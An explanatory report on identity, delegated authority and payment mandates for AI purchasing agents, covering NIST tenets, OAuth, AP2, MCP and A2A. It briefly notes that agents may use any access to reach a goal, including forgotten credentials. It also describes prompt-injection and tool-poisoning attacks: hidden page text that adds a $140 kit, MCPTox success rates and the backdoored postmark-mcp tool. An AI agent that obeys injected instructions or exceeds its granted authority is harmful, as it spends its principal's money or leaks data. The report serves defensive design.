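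Once an agent has been identified, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The system should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. If the purchasing agent attempts a $2,400 order, a fixed rule outside the model must refuse it, however good the model's reasons sound. The system should also record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter.

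NIST intends the tenets to work together. Its example is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that someone tricks into using that access on their behalf. A seller's web page, for instance, might contain hidden text telling the purchasing agent to pay an old invoice. Knowing the agent's identity would not stop the payment. NIST's answer combines delegation, minimal access, policy that is kept separate from the agent's own choices, and access decisions that come out the same way every time. How strictly an organisation applies these measures depends on the setting, the tools the agent can use and the risk of the transactions.

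The tenets are goals, so nobody can yet test a product for conformance with them, and NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every one. Their scope may also be limited. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's note on the February proposal, observed that the project did not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. NIST has since added consumer uses, in which a shopper's agent may well meet unfamiliar sellers, but this does not in itself give strangers a way to recognise each other. The parts firm can use the tenets to organise its own arrangements and to question its supplier. They are much less useful to the seller because they don't specify whose credentials to trust.

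### The missing issuer

Every credential described so far depends on someone vouching for it, and the seller has to know whom to trust. Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt with this problem in mind. When software on a website requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt sets it a small task that only someone in control of the site could complete, checks the result and issues the certificate. Agents need something similar because they are so numerous and short-lived. If each credential required a fee or a form, honest small firms would be the first to give up.

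The comparison with Let's Encrypt fails because an issuer of agent credentials would have to check more. Let's Encrypt confirms that an applicant controls a domain, which a machine can do in seconds. It does not check who owns the domain, so a fraudulent shop can also get a valid certificate. Connecting a key to a company that will pay its bills requires checking a company register and getting some evidence that the applicant speaks for the company. Those checks cost money, and an issuer that makes a mistake may face a claim from the seller who relied on it.

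One answer is for an outside issuer to check the parts firm slowly, perhaps once a year, and for the firm's own system to then issue a new credential to each agent automatically. The issuer would never need to know how many agents the firm runs or when it runs them. Much of this already exists, since banks and company registers check firms every day. The missing part is a list of acceptable checkers that comes with sellers' software, as a list of certificate authorities comes with a browser.

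Several kinds of organisation could vouch for firms, but each has a weakness. The law requires banks to identify their customers. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau and four other regulators said that banks may accept verifiable credentials when they check customers, but that doesn't oblige any bank to issue them for agents. Payment networks already connect cardholders with merchants, but they can do little for a message or a contract that involves no card. The European Union is building digital identity wallets, but Otsuka and colleagues note that these are designed for citizens. AI developers know who pays for an account, but a firm that runs an open model on its own machines has no such account. Specialist companies such as Vouched, which offers checks under the name Know Your Agent, are new enough that a small seller may never have heard of them.

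Credentials could come from one central issuer or from many. A single issuer is easiest for the seller, which would have one name to recognise and one set of rules to read. It would also be a single point of failure and could shut a firm out of trade by refusing it a credential. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio argues that if authority sits with an AI provider serving millions of users, one failure could create "staggering liabilities". He would keep the keys and permissions on the user's device. His company sells that design, but the risk he describes is real.

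Having many issuers avoids the bottleneck but creates two other problems. Otsuka and colleagues find that today's products use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities, so a credential from one may be unusable in another. One insecure issuer also endangers everyone who relies on the list of trusted issuers. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, obtained false certificates for Google's sites, and browsers accepted them until browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists.

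That episode also shows that browser makers can drop a bad certificate authority without bringing the web down, because many authorities issue certificates and a handful of browser makers decide which ones count. The same arrangement looks like the most workable one for agents, but no one yet plays the browser makers' role. Payment networks and the companies that filter traffic for large numbers of websites are plausible candidates. Whoever keeps the list of trusted authorities will have considerable power over which firms can trade, so the rules for joining and for appealing a refusal deserve as much attention as the cryptography.

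### What identification costs in privacy

Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, argues that every action should be traceable to the verified person or organisation that authorised it. Otherwise, a log records what happened but not who is accountable. The rule is hard to dispute when a company orders brackets, and it reveals little because the company's name is usually a matter of public record. It raises more privacy concerns when the principal is a private person.

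Flanagan describes people who use agents to manage a medical condition, look for affordable housing or find new work without alerting their current clients. Websites and data brokers already track what people look at, but an agent's requests can reveal more because they may contain the person's purpose and limits. For example, visits to airline sites reveal an interest in flying, while a request for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out also reveals the traveller's health, budget and job search.

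No single company in that transaction needs all the information about it. The privacy risk comes from an identifier that stays the same across sites, because anyone who collects the records can link them. Even a signature that contains no name can be such an identifier if each user has a separate, permanent key. If the supplier uses one key for all its customers, the signature doesn't single out any of them, but the seller can't tell them apart in a dispute. Choosing a key therefore involves a tradeoff between privacy and accountability, and the best choice depends on whether the agent is reading or buying.

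If websites accepted only agents tied to government documents, people without those documents could not use agents there. The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity in 2021. Someone with a disability who relies on an agent to use badly designed websites would also lose access if the agent had no accepted credential, even though that person may hold a passport. A site can reduce the harm by requiring no credentials from agents that only read, and by accepting other evidence, such as a deposit or payment in advance, from those that buy.

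Anonymity has legitimate uses beyond these hardships. A tenant may want to read about eviction law without leaving a name at every site. Requiring every agent to always identify its user would take away a freedom people have when they browse themselves. Sellers could also use a lasting identity to quote each customer a different price, which is one reason Indicio wants credentials that cannot be linked from one use to the next.

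### Telling the counterparty only what it needs

An agent can prove its authority without revealing everything in its credential. In the design that Biometric Update describes, the seller's agent could see a proof, signed by a party it trusts, that a $1,850 order is within the purchasing agent's limit, without seeing that the limit is $2,000. The buyer's key can stay on the buyer's device, separate from the model that does the reasoning. The purchasing agent asks the device for permission and receives a signed mandate for one amount, one counterparty and one transaction, which nobody can reuse.

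The protection is weaker if a seller can ask repeatedly. The seller could ask whether the agent can spend $1,000, then $1,500 or $500 depending on the answer, and keep halving the gap. Eleven questions are enough to find any limit up to $2,000 to the nearest dollar. The buyer's wallet therefore has to restrict the number of proofs per order, or produce one only for a price the buyer is ready to accept.

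Other details can identify people even when the credential doesn't. The seller needs an address to ship the brackets to. An unusual part number, the time of the request and the network it came from may be enough to recognise a returning customer. Hiding the firm's name from the seller achieves little for a physical product, though it can work well for a downloaded file.

If an intermediary keeps the buyer's name and releases it only for legal action, the seller depends on an organisation that may be in another country or may have closed by the time a dispute begins. Getting the name could also cost more than the order was worth. A seller who accepts an anonymous buyer on these terms would be wise to ask for payment in advance.

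Sellers can also ask for more information than they need, and a buyer in a hurry may agree. Galluzzo warns of consent exhaustion, in which people get so many requests for approval that they stop reading them. The parts firm can spare its staff these requests by deciding in advance what its agent may disclose. The agent would give the company's name and a delivery address to any seller it orders from, show proof of authority for the agreed price, and refuse to reveal its budget or the other quotes. A seller that insists on more would have to ask a person.

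## Granting an agent limited authority

Even if a seller knows which firm sent the purchasing agent, it doesn't know what the firm has allowed the agent to do. The firm has to grant its agent limited authority and express that grant in a form outsiders can check.

### Why lending a password or key fails

The quickest way to let the purchasing agent pay for parts is to give it an employee's password for the firm's payment account. The agent can then do whatever the employee may do, which might include adding a card or changing the delivery address. The firm can tell the agent to spend no more than $2,000, but the payment service doesn't receive that instruction and so can't enforce it.

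API keys have similar problems. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that a key does not prove who is using it. Anyone who copies a key can use it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key also tends to give access to everything a service offers, and a long-lived key may still work months after the purchasing agent has finished a one-hour job.

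Agents make broad access more dangerous because they try several routes to a goal. An employee who can delete the supplier list has little reason to, while an agent that meets an obstacle may try anything its access allows. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to get more access, so the firm also has to revoke its old credentials.

A borrowed login can also mislead the service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that helps a physician and logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had all of a physician's abilities and opens every patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks.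 With a record of this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

### An OAuth grant to one agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one piece of software use part of a person's account at another service. For example, a calendar service can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The purchasing agent could access the firm's payment account in the same way.

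1. The agent's software sends an employee to the payment service's own login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The employee logs in there, so the agent never sees the password, and approves the request.
3. The payment service issues an access token, a string of characters that represents those permissions and expires after a set time.
4. The agent sends the token with each payment request, and the service checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

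The firm can cancel the token without changing the password. But a traditional OAuth permission is a short label such as "make payments", which doesn't limit the amount or payee. Fisher and Galluzzo mention an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more specific permissions, such as paying up to $2,000 for machine parts. They also recommend tying the token to a secret key that only the agent holds. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, but a thief who copies this kind would also need the key.

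### What the second step loses

Suppose the firm also needs a discontinued bearing. The purchasing agent engages a sourcing agent, run by another company, that specialises in finding old stock. The sourcing agent finds the bearing and has to pay for it from the firm's account. It could get access to the account in several ways, but each would leave the payment service without some information.

| How the sourcing agent gets access | What the payment service sees | What the service may miss |
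|---|---|---|
| It borrows the purchasing agent's token | The purchasing agent, acting for the firm | Another company's agent is using the token |
| It uses credentials of its own | The sourcing agent | The firm, and every limit the firm set |
| It exchanges the token for a new one in its own name | The firm and the sourcing agent | Who passed the authority on, and what limits they added |

Token exchange is the best of these. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the new token names the user and the agent separately, so the service can tell the agent from the firm it acts for. They conclude that OAuth handles a single step well, but that no production-ready standard lets every service along a longer chain trace the authority back to the person who granted it.

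South and colleagues try to keep this information together with three signed tokens. The first identifies the user and comes from an identity provider, a company that confirms logins. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which states what the agent may do and until when. This token also contains references to the other two, such as digital fingerprints, so nobody can attach the grant to a different agent. It can include an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn the grant.

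Their design describes a user's grant to one agent. To cover the sourcing agent as well, the purchasing agent could sign another delegation token containing a fingerprint of its own grant. The payment service could then follow the fingerprints back to the firm. It would have to trust every signature in the chain and understand every limit, but Otsuka and colleagues find that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing limits. According to NIST, a specification called Transaction Tokens is exploring how to carry authority along such a chain and reduce it at each step.

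The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group, sets rules that a firm can adopt before the formats are settled. Authority should narrow at each step and must never exceed what the party passing it on has. The service that performs the action must also check the authority, because a check made when the request enters the system doesn't cover what happens afterward. A firm should also cap the number of steps in chains it controls. It can't do this for an outside company's agents, so it should at least limit how much authority it gives them and for how long.

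### What each grant should record

In a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, listed the facts every grant should record, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The table applies her list to the two grants in the example.

| Field | The firm's grant | The purchasing agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
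| Principal | The parts firm | The parts firm |
| Grantor | The purchasing manager | The purchasing agent |
| Actor | The purchasing agent | The sourcing agent |
| Permitted acts and limits | Buy machine parts for up to $2,000 in total | Buy one bearing for up to $500 |
| Individual or joint action | Alone | Alone |
| Validity and status | 9:00 Monday to 9:00 Tuesday, active | 10:00 to 11:00 Monday, active |
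| Further delegation | Allowed once | Not allowed |

The principal stays the same in both grants even though the grantor changes. If the second grant named only the purchasing agent, the seller of the bearing would not know which company owed the money. Joint action matters when a firm requires two signatures, because an agent with only one manager's approval has no authority yet.

Eichholtzer also rated how well existing infrastructure can answer the questions that a government service must ask before it lets an agent act.

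- Strong: authenticating the person who approves the action, through a national ID system.
- Partial: establishing on whose behalf the agent acts.
- Weak: proving that someone may represent a company, which often rests on administrative records alone.
- To be built: confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority.

These are one specialist's broad ratings of public infrastructure and will be wrong for some countries, but they help locate the parts firm's problem. The purchasing manager can probably prove who she is, but she may have trouble proving to a stranger that she can commit the firm to a purchase. If the person who starts a chain of grants has no authority to give, the chain is of little use, even if every grant in it is correctly signed.

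A service can check a grant in its own records, ask an authoritative outside source, or accept a signed document that the agent carries. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is an outside source that lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. A signed document works without a connection, but it can't show whether the firm has since changed or withdrawn the grant, which is why the buyer of server hardware overspent. A service could accept the document for a small purchase and ask the outside source about a large one.

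### Calculating what the second agent may spend

At 10:20 on Monday the sourcing agent tries to pay $700 for a bearing. The firm's grant would cover that amount, but the purchasing agent passed on authority for only $500, so the payment service rejects the payment. The sourcing agent can ask the purchasing agent for a larger grant, which would be a new decision with its own record.

In general, an agent's effective authority is the intersection of all the grants in the chain, so every grant has to permit the action. The lowest spending limit and the earliest deadline apply. A $400 request at 11:05 fails because the sourcing agent's hour is over, even though the firm's grant runs until Tuesday. If the firm approved sellers A, B and C, and the purchasing agent passed on permission for C and D, the sourcing agent may buy only from C. The rule also limits the effect of mistakes. If the purchasing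 agent is tricked by hostile text into passing on a $5,000 limit, the sourcing agent can still spend at most $2,000.

Software can easily compare amounts and times, but descriptions of goods are harder. Suppose a firm authorizes its agent to buy "machine parts" and the agent tries to buy a bearing. The payment service has to determine whether a bearing is a machine part. If it can't, it should refuse the payment or refer it to a person. The firm could list part numbers instead, which would make the comparison easier but rule out unlisted substitutes that would have worked.

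The sourcing agent's own permissions must not count toward what it may do for another company. Its owner may have given it a $10,000 credit line with a dealer for other work. The Coalition for Secure AI would keep such permissions separate from those an agent uses on someone else's behalf. Otherwise, the sourcing agent could use its own credit line for the $700 request, and the two companies would later argue about who owes the money.

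The intersection rule does not stop several agents from overspending a shared budget. Suppose the purchasing agent buys the 40 brackets for $1,850, and the sourcing agent then finds a bearing for $400. Each payment is within its own limit, but together they exceed the firm's $2,000 budget. The payment service therefore needs a running total of what all agents have spent under each grant. A new payment *r* may go ahead only if *s* + *r* ≤ *B* for every grant in the chain, where *s* is the amount already spent under that grant and *B* is its budget. The bearing payment passes under the sourcing agent's grant, since 0 + 400 is less than 500, but fails under the firm's grant, since 1,850 + 400 is more than 2,000.

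A signature can't replace this running total, because a signed grant doesn't change when the agent spends money. Every payment has to pass through one ledger. If the agents pay through two services that don't share their records, neither has the full total. The ledger must also check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step, or two $1,200 orders that arrive at the same moment could both be approved against the same $2,000.

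The purchasing agent could avoid the race by setting $500 aside when it makes the second grant. It would then have only $1,500 left and could not buy the brackets until the sourcing agent's hour ended. Reserving money suits a firm that must be sure the second purchase can go through, but a firm that wants to use its whole budget and can tolerate a late refusal may prefer a shared total.

Even a perfect ledger tracks only money. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that two agents can together do something that neither could do alone. If the purchasing agent may read the firm's confidential price list but write only to approved sellers, and the sourcing agent may write to anybody, the purchasing agent can pass the list to the sourcing agent, which can send it outside the firm. To prevent this, the firm has to control what its agent tells other agents as well as what it lets them spend.

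### Signed payment mandates

Payment mandates are signed documents that record what a buyer has approved. The most detailed public specification is for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the record into a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay.

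If the buyer is present, she approves the finished order and its payment. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she approves conditions in advance, such as acceptable items and a maximum price. She does this on a trusted screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model. The approved conditions include the agent's public key so another agent can't use them.

After the purchasing agent chooses the brackets, the merchant signs the proposed order. The agent then signs a final checkout mandate and a final payment mandate, both tied to that order by a digital fingerprint. It sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which could be the firm's bank or a wallet company. The provider checks the mandate and releases a payment credential limited to this purchase. The merchant receives that credential with the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the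 two belong together.

| Party | What it can verify | What it can't tell from the mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The agent has approval for this exact order, and the order fits the buyer's conditions on items and sellers | How much more the buyer would have paid |
| Bank or wallet company | The payment matches the approved amount, payee and payment method | Which items are in the order |
| Buyer | What she approved, what order the merchant signed, and whether each side accepted it | Whether the parts exist or are any good |

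Each party normally sees only what it needs. In UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 works with, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. In a dispute, the parties can use the fingerprint to link the two mandates. AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others, so the mandates provide evidence about who should bear a loss but do not settle the question.

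The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed. AP2 lets a recognised agent provider sign in the buyer's place. If the parts firm's software supplier signed for the purchasing manager, the bank would have the supplier's statement that she approved the conditions, which is weaker evidence than her own signature.

AP2 can express a budget like the firm's. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a total that applies across repeated payments, and whoever checks a payment against that total has to add up earlier spending. The protocol relies mainly on the part of the agent that runs outside the language model to stop the agent from using one approval for several orders. Banks, networks and processors may reject overlapping payments but don't have to, so a firm should ask its provider whether it rejects them.

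AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents but names no unit for the total budget, and its example budget is written as 1000.00 in US dollars. A programmer who enters $2,000 as 200000 for both limits could authorise a total of $200,000.

Version 0.2 fits the parts firm poorly in two other ways. The firm can restrict payments to named merchants, but it is looking for sellers it doesn't know yet. Without that restriction, the agent can pay a fraudster. The firm could let the agent search freely and then have the purchasing manager approve the chosen seller. Version 0.2 also does not cover grants from one shopping agent to another, so it does not define how to pass $500 on to the sourcing agent.

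The agent payment services from Mastercard and Visa are another option, but recognising that an agent made a purchase does not prove what its principal approved. Before relying on any of these services, the firm should find out which limits are sent with the payment, who enforces them, and what signed record it gets afterwards.

### When hostile text misuses a valid permission

Suppose a seller's product page contains hidden text saying that these brackets are unsafe without a $140 mounting kit. The purchasing agent adds the kit to its order. Its identity is genuine, its token is valid and the total of $1,990 is under the limit, so every check passes and the firm pays for something it didn't want. This is the confused-deputy problem, which NIST's design tenets also address. Engineers have known about it since 1988, but language models make it worse because they read instructions and data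 in the same form. A compromised tool can deceive the agent in the same way.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and treats every language model, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. Ordinary code has to do the checking, and its job is to limit the loss when the model makes a bad decision. In the parts firm's case, each of these checks would remove some of an attacker's options:

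- A list of acceptable part numbers blocks the mounting kit.
- A list of approved payees keeps the money from going to an unknown account.
- A fixed delivery address prevents an attacker from redirecting the parts.
- A short expiry time leaves an attacker less time to act.
- A running total caps the loss even if the other checks fail.

An attacker who gets past every other safeguard can still take whatever is left in the budget, up to $2,000. A smaller grant reduces this potential loss, which is a good reason to give the sourcing agent only $500 even if the firm trusts it. Spending limits don't protect confidential data, so the firm still has to keep that data out of the agent's reach.

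Someone has to turn the firm's wishes into rules that software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a person describe the limits in plain language, a language model translate them into structured rules, and the person check the result. They consider plain language too ambiguous to be the only control, since people and models can disagree about what "sensitive data" covers. They would apply the strict rules to resources, such as files, accounts and websites, because a system can list these far more easily than every task an agent might attempt.

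The translation from instruction to rules can also go wrong. An instruction to buy "parts for the press" could become permission to buy anything from a seller of press parts. South and colleagues leave testing this step to later work. For now, the purchasing manager should read the amounts, payees and dates in the finished rules. She could also try an order that ought to fail, such as one for $2,001.

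### Too many requests for approval

A firm that doesn't trust its rules may want a person to approve everything, but this can make the agent less safe by causing the consent exhaustion that Galluzzo warns of. He and Fisher compare it to an attack in which a criminal with a stolen password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. If the purchasing manager approves 25 harmless price enquiries in a morning, she may not look closely at the 26th request, which changes the seller's bank account. The log will show that a person authorised the payment, even though nobody considered it carefully.

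Approval requests also have to reach users who are away from the screen. Otsuka and colleagues describe a method in which an identity provider sends the request to the user's phone and gives the agent a token once the user approves. This could work for a few unusual orders a day, but they conclude that it cannot keep up with the pace of autonomous agents.

South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and human approval for rare or sensitive ones. The parts firm could let its agent request quotes freely and ask the purchasing manager only about a new payee, a different delivery address or an order above $500. The request should show these details plainly, because she can't judge one that reads only "the agent wants to continue". A fraudster who learns the threshold may keep each order at $499, so the limit on the running total still has to cover purchases that nobody reviews.

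AI companies are also working on what Fisher and Galluzzo call flight plans, in which a person approves all of the agent's intended steps at once instead of one at a time. This would reduce interruptions. But the person approves the plan before the agent has read any seller's page, so software outside the model has to compare each later step with the plan and stop the agent if a step doesn't match.

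Many agents can ask the user for more information during a task, so a manipulated agent could ask for a password. The firm should tell its staff never to give the agent a credential in a conversation, even if the agent says it can't finish the order without one.

### Does permission reveal intent?

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer for agents shows a website "who's knocking" but not "whether to open the door". Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that hostile text or an agent's own error can cause it to act outside its instructions a moment after a service has checked it, even if its credentials are perfect. NIST also asked in its February concept paper how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

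The objection is correct, but "intent" can mean what the principal wanted, what the agent is about to do, or what a dishonest principal is secretly planning. Signed conditions are useful evidence of what the principal wanted, but not proof, since the purchasing manager may have approved a list without reading it. A seller can still check that the order matches what she approved.

A credential can't be used to predict an agent's next action. South and colleagues would let a delegation token include a summary of the agent's goal, which could help a website direct an honest agent to the right page. But a hostile agent can also declare a harmless goal, so the summary shouldn't give the agent any extra access. Instead of relying on a prediction, the payment service can check each action when the agent attempts it. It can refuse the sourcing agent's attempt to spend $700 without knowing the reason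 for it.

This works less well when every action is allowed and the harm comes from the combination or the purpose. Biometric Update reports that William Zhang of the World Bank compares running a group of agents to hosting a party for teenagers, where the host can check who comes in but still has to watch what the guests do together. Because guardrails can't cover every case, he would add monitoring of individual agents and of the group.

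A dishonest principal is the hardest case, because a real company could approve a purchase within its budget and still plan to misuse the product. This matters little to a seller of brackets, which can largely protect itself by waiting for payment. A seller of toxic chemicals also needs to make the checks it would make on a human customer, such as asking for a licence and a plausible reason for the order, and it should refuse the sale if the agent can't provide them.

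## Common protocols, registries and rules of access

A purchasing agent first has to find a seller and learn whether the seller's website allows agents. The two sides then need a common message format, because a seller can't use a signed mandate that its software can't read.

### Connecting an agent to a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, such as a search of a stock database, and any agent that supports the protocol can use them.

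The agent's software first requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a form for the inputs. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The software then sends the completed form, and the server returns a result.

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) reports that the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was still the latest in early September. In earlier versions, the client and server opened a session, and the server kept track of it. Now every request carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it, according to the project's post on the release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server has to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the agent a reference to send back with the next call. These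 changes make it easier to run a tool for many visitors.

The client's name in these requests is only text, which an impostor can copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that MCP puts identity out of scope by design. MCP does support OAuth for protected tools, and the July release tightened the OAuth rules, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). But an agent can follow the protocol and still not know whether a tool does what it is described as doing.

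### Connecting one agent to another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies work on a task together without access to each other's internal workings. It covers exchanges in which, for example, a seller's agent asks questions, works for several hours and returns with a counter-offer. Microsoft (2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable release.

Each A2A agent has an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its owner's web domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name, its skills, and the addresses and message formats it accepts. With both protocols, the order for brackets could go like this:

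1. Search: the purchasing agent calls a parts directory's search tool through MCP and gets the web domains of three sellers.
2. Card: its software fetches one seller's agent card and finds that the seller's agent can give quotes and take orders.
3. Connection: the software picks the first interface on the card that it supports. If it supports none of them, it stops.
4. Quote: the purchasing agent asks for 40 brackets by Thursday. The seller's agent opens a task, asks which grade of steel the firm needs, and quotes $1,850.
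5. Payment: the firm's own software checks the price against the budget and asks the purchasing manager to approve the new seller. The payment then goes through another system, such as AP2.
6. Order: the seller's agent confirms the order and marks the task complete. The purchasing agent uses another MCP tool to enter the order in the firm's stock system.

Small mismatches can break the third step. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns that a client must state version 1.0 in every request, because a request without a version number counts as version 0.3.

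A2A also doesn't define the commercial meaning of a message. Both agents could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether $1,850 includes delivery, unless they share a format for orders, such as UCP. When a task is "complete", the seller's agent has finished its work, but the brackets may not have shipped yet.

Version 1.0 of A2A lets the owner sign the card so that a buyer can detect changes to it. But a fraudster can also sign a card. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the signature protects only the card's integrity, and that A2A relies on other protocols for identity and authorization.

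### How a registry entry begins and ends

An agent card helps only a purchasing agent that already has the seller's domain. Finding unfamiliar tools and agents requires a registry.

The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, manages entries in a typical way. The developer writes a short file with the server's name, description, version and location, and proves control of the name. If the name begins with a GitHub account, the developer logs in to that account. If it begins with a web domain, the developer adds a record that only someone in control of the domain could add.

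The registry then checks the file's format and confirms that the software package has the matching name. It stores only the entry, while the code stays on a package site or the developer's own server. To update a tool, the developer publishes a new entry with a new version number. To remove one, the developer or a moderator marks its entry as deleted.

These checks make it harder to impersonate another developer, but they don't verify what the code does. Removing an entry also has limited effect, because other directories may have copied it and firms that installed the tool still have it.

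A vetted registry reviews each entry before listing it. The comparison below assumes that reviewers inspect the code and inspect it again after major updates.

| | Open registry | Vetted registry |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wide, including rare and abandoned tools | Narrower, so a buyer may miss the only seller of an old part |
| Cost | Cheap to join, but every user has to check tools separately | Someone has to pay the reviewers |
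| Delay | Often minutes | Days or weeks, with another wait after a major update |
| Power over entrants | Mostly removal of spam and known malware | A refusal can keep a competitor out of the market |

Reviewers may be able to cover a large share of use by starting with a few thousand tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Servers from registered companies held only 8,469 of these tools, about 5%, but accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads. However, agents may never have called a downloaded tool, and a tool with a company's name on it may not have been tested.

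The purchasing agent could use an open registry for price research and a vetted list for any tool that handles money or confidential files. Several organisations could publish such lists, which would limit the power of each. It also matters whether the firm can download the list. According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, if a business has to check an agent against a central list each time, the list's operator sees every booking, can charge for each check and can stop the agent by going offline.

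### Tools that AI helped to write

Registries have to handle rapid growth. Stein found about 4,888 public MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same period.

AI coding agents help build many new servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's own summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 55% for January 2026.

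Stein searched each server's code repository for four kinds of evidence:

- a line naming a coding agent as co-author of a change
- a settings file for an AI coding tool
- a change or proposed change from a known AI account
- a mention of an AI tool in the notes on a change

One piece of evidence was enough for a server to count, even if a developer had added a settings file and then written all the code alone. But the method misses developers who paste in AI-written code without labelling it, and Stein considers the result an underestimate. Some coding agents add the co-author line automatically, so part of the increase may come from better labelling.

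The finding matters to registries mainly because writing a tool now takes less human effort, while reviewing one still takes a lot. Stein's final sample contains 19,388 servers, or about 1,200 for each month of the study. At two hours per review, checking them as they appeared would take about 15 full-time reviewers, not counting updates. A large company could afford that, but a volunteer project probably couldn't. Automated scans can help reviewers decide where to start, though they share some of the weaknesses of the tools they check. The finding doesn't show that AI wrote 62% of the code, that it worked without people, or that the tools are less safe.

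### One altered tool, many agents

Suppose the purchasing agent, a hospital's supply agent and a charity's shipping agent all use the same public tool to compare freight rates, though their organisations are unconnected. If an intruder changes the tool's description, all three models may read the new text the next time they load the list of tools. If the tool runs on its developer's server, the change takes effect without any of the organisations installing anything.

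In tool poisoning, someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The model may follow them even if it never calls that tool, because it reads every description before choosing one. It could then misuse a different, sound tool, such as the one that sends a firm's email.

Wang and colleagues measured this in *MCPTox* (2025). They built 1,312 test cases around poisoned descriptions, using 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. They gave ordinary requests to agents based on 20 language models and recorded whether each agent carried out the hidden instruction. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases with OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attributed to these models being better at following instructions.

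Every test case contained an attack, so these rates don't measure how common poisoned tools are. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. The study does show that firms should not have relied on those models to detect poisoned tool descriptions.

*Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Island scanned 33,563 published server builds and 475,865 tools. Island's rules flagged at least one concern in 49% of the builds, and 36% matched a rule that Island prioritises for security review. Island didn't confirm that attackers could exploit these matches, so the figures don't measure how many MCP servers are dangerous.

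A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. In September 2025, the security firm Koi found that a new version of postmark-mcp, an email tool on the package site npm, secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. The previous 15 versions had worked as expected. A company that tested one of those versions and then accepted updates automatically would have installed the harmful one.

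### What a signed release proves

A developer can sign each release of a tool with a private key. The user's software checks the signature and rejects the release if anyone has changed it since. Some package sites also publish a signed record of which source code and build system produced a release, so a reviewer can check that it matches the public code.

The signature proves that someone with the developer's key approved these exact files, but it does not show that the files are safe. The developer may be dishonest or may have made a mistake, and anyone who steals the key can sign malicious code. In the postmark-mcp case, a signature from the tool's publisher would have been valid on the harmful version too.

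Signatures still stop other people from altering a release unnoticed, and they help investigators find the account responsible for a bad one. But a signed package offers little protection if the tool runs on a remote server, since the server's operator can replace the code without sending the user a new package.

The parts firm can reduce the remaining risk by approving a specific version of each installed tool and testing updates before accepting them. It can also keep a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and block the tool if the description changes. The limits on data and spending that protect the firm against hidden text on web pages also protect it against poisoned tools.

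The fingerprint would catch a poisoned description, but not a server that keeps the same description and starts returning false prices. To catch false prices, the firm could compare a sample of freight quotes with the carriers' own websites.

### How a site can state its rules

Website owners may not want even a safe, well-identified agent on their sites. They have long used robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages automated visitors should stay away from. The file can't block visitors that ignore it, and some companies don't apply it to software that fetches a page at a user's request. It can list the checkout page as off limits, but it can't specify that an agent may buy after its principal has approved the price.

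A site can put more detailed conditions in its terms of use, but these are long, and an agent may misread or never open them. The site can also block agents, but only those it can recognise. Signed web requests help it recognise agents that identify themselves honestly.

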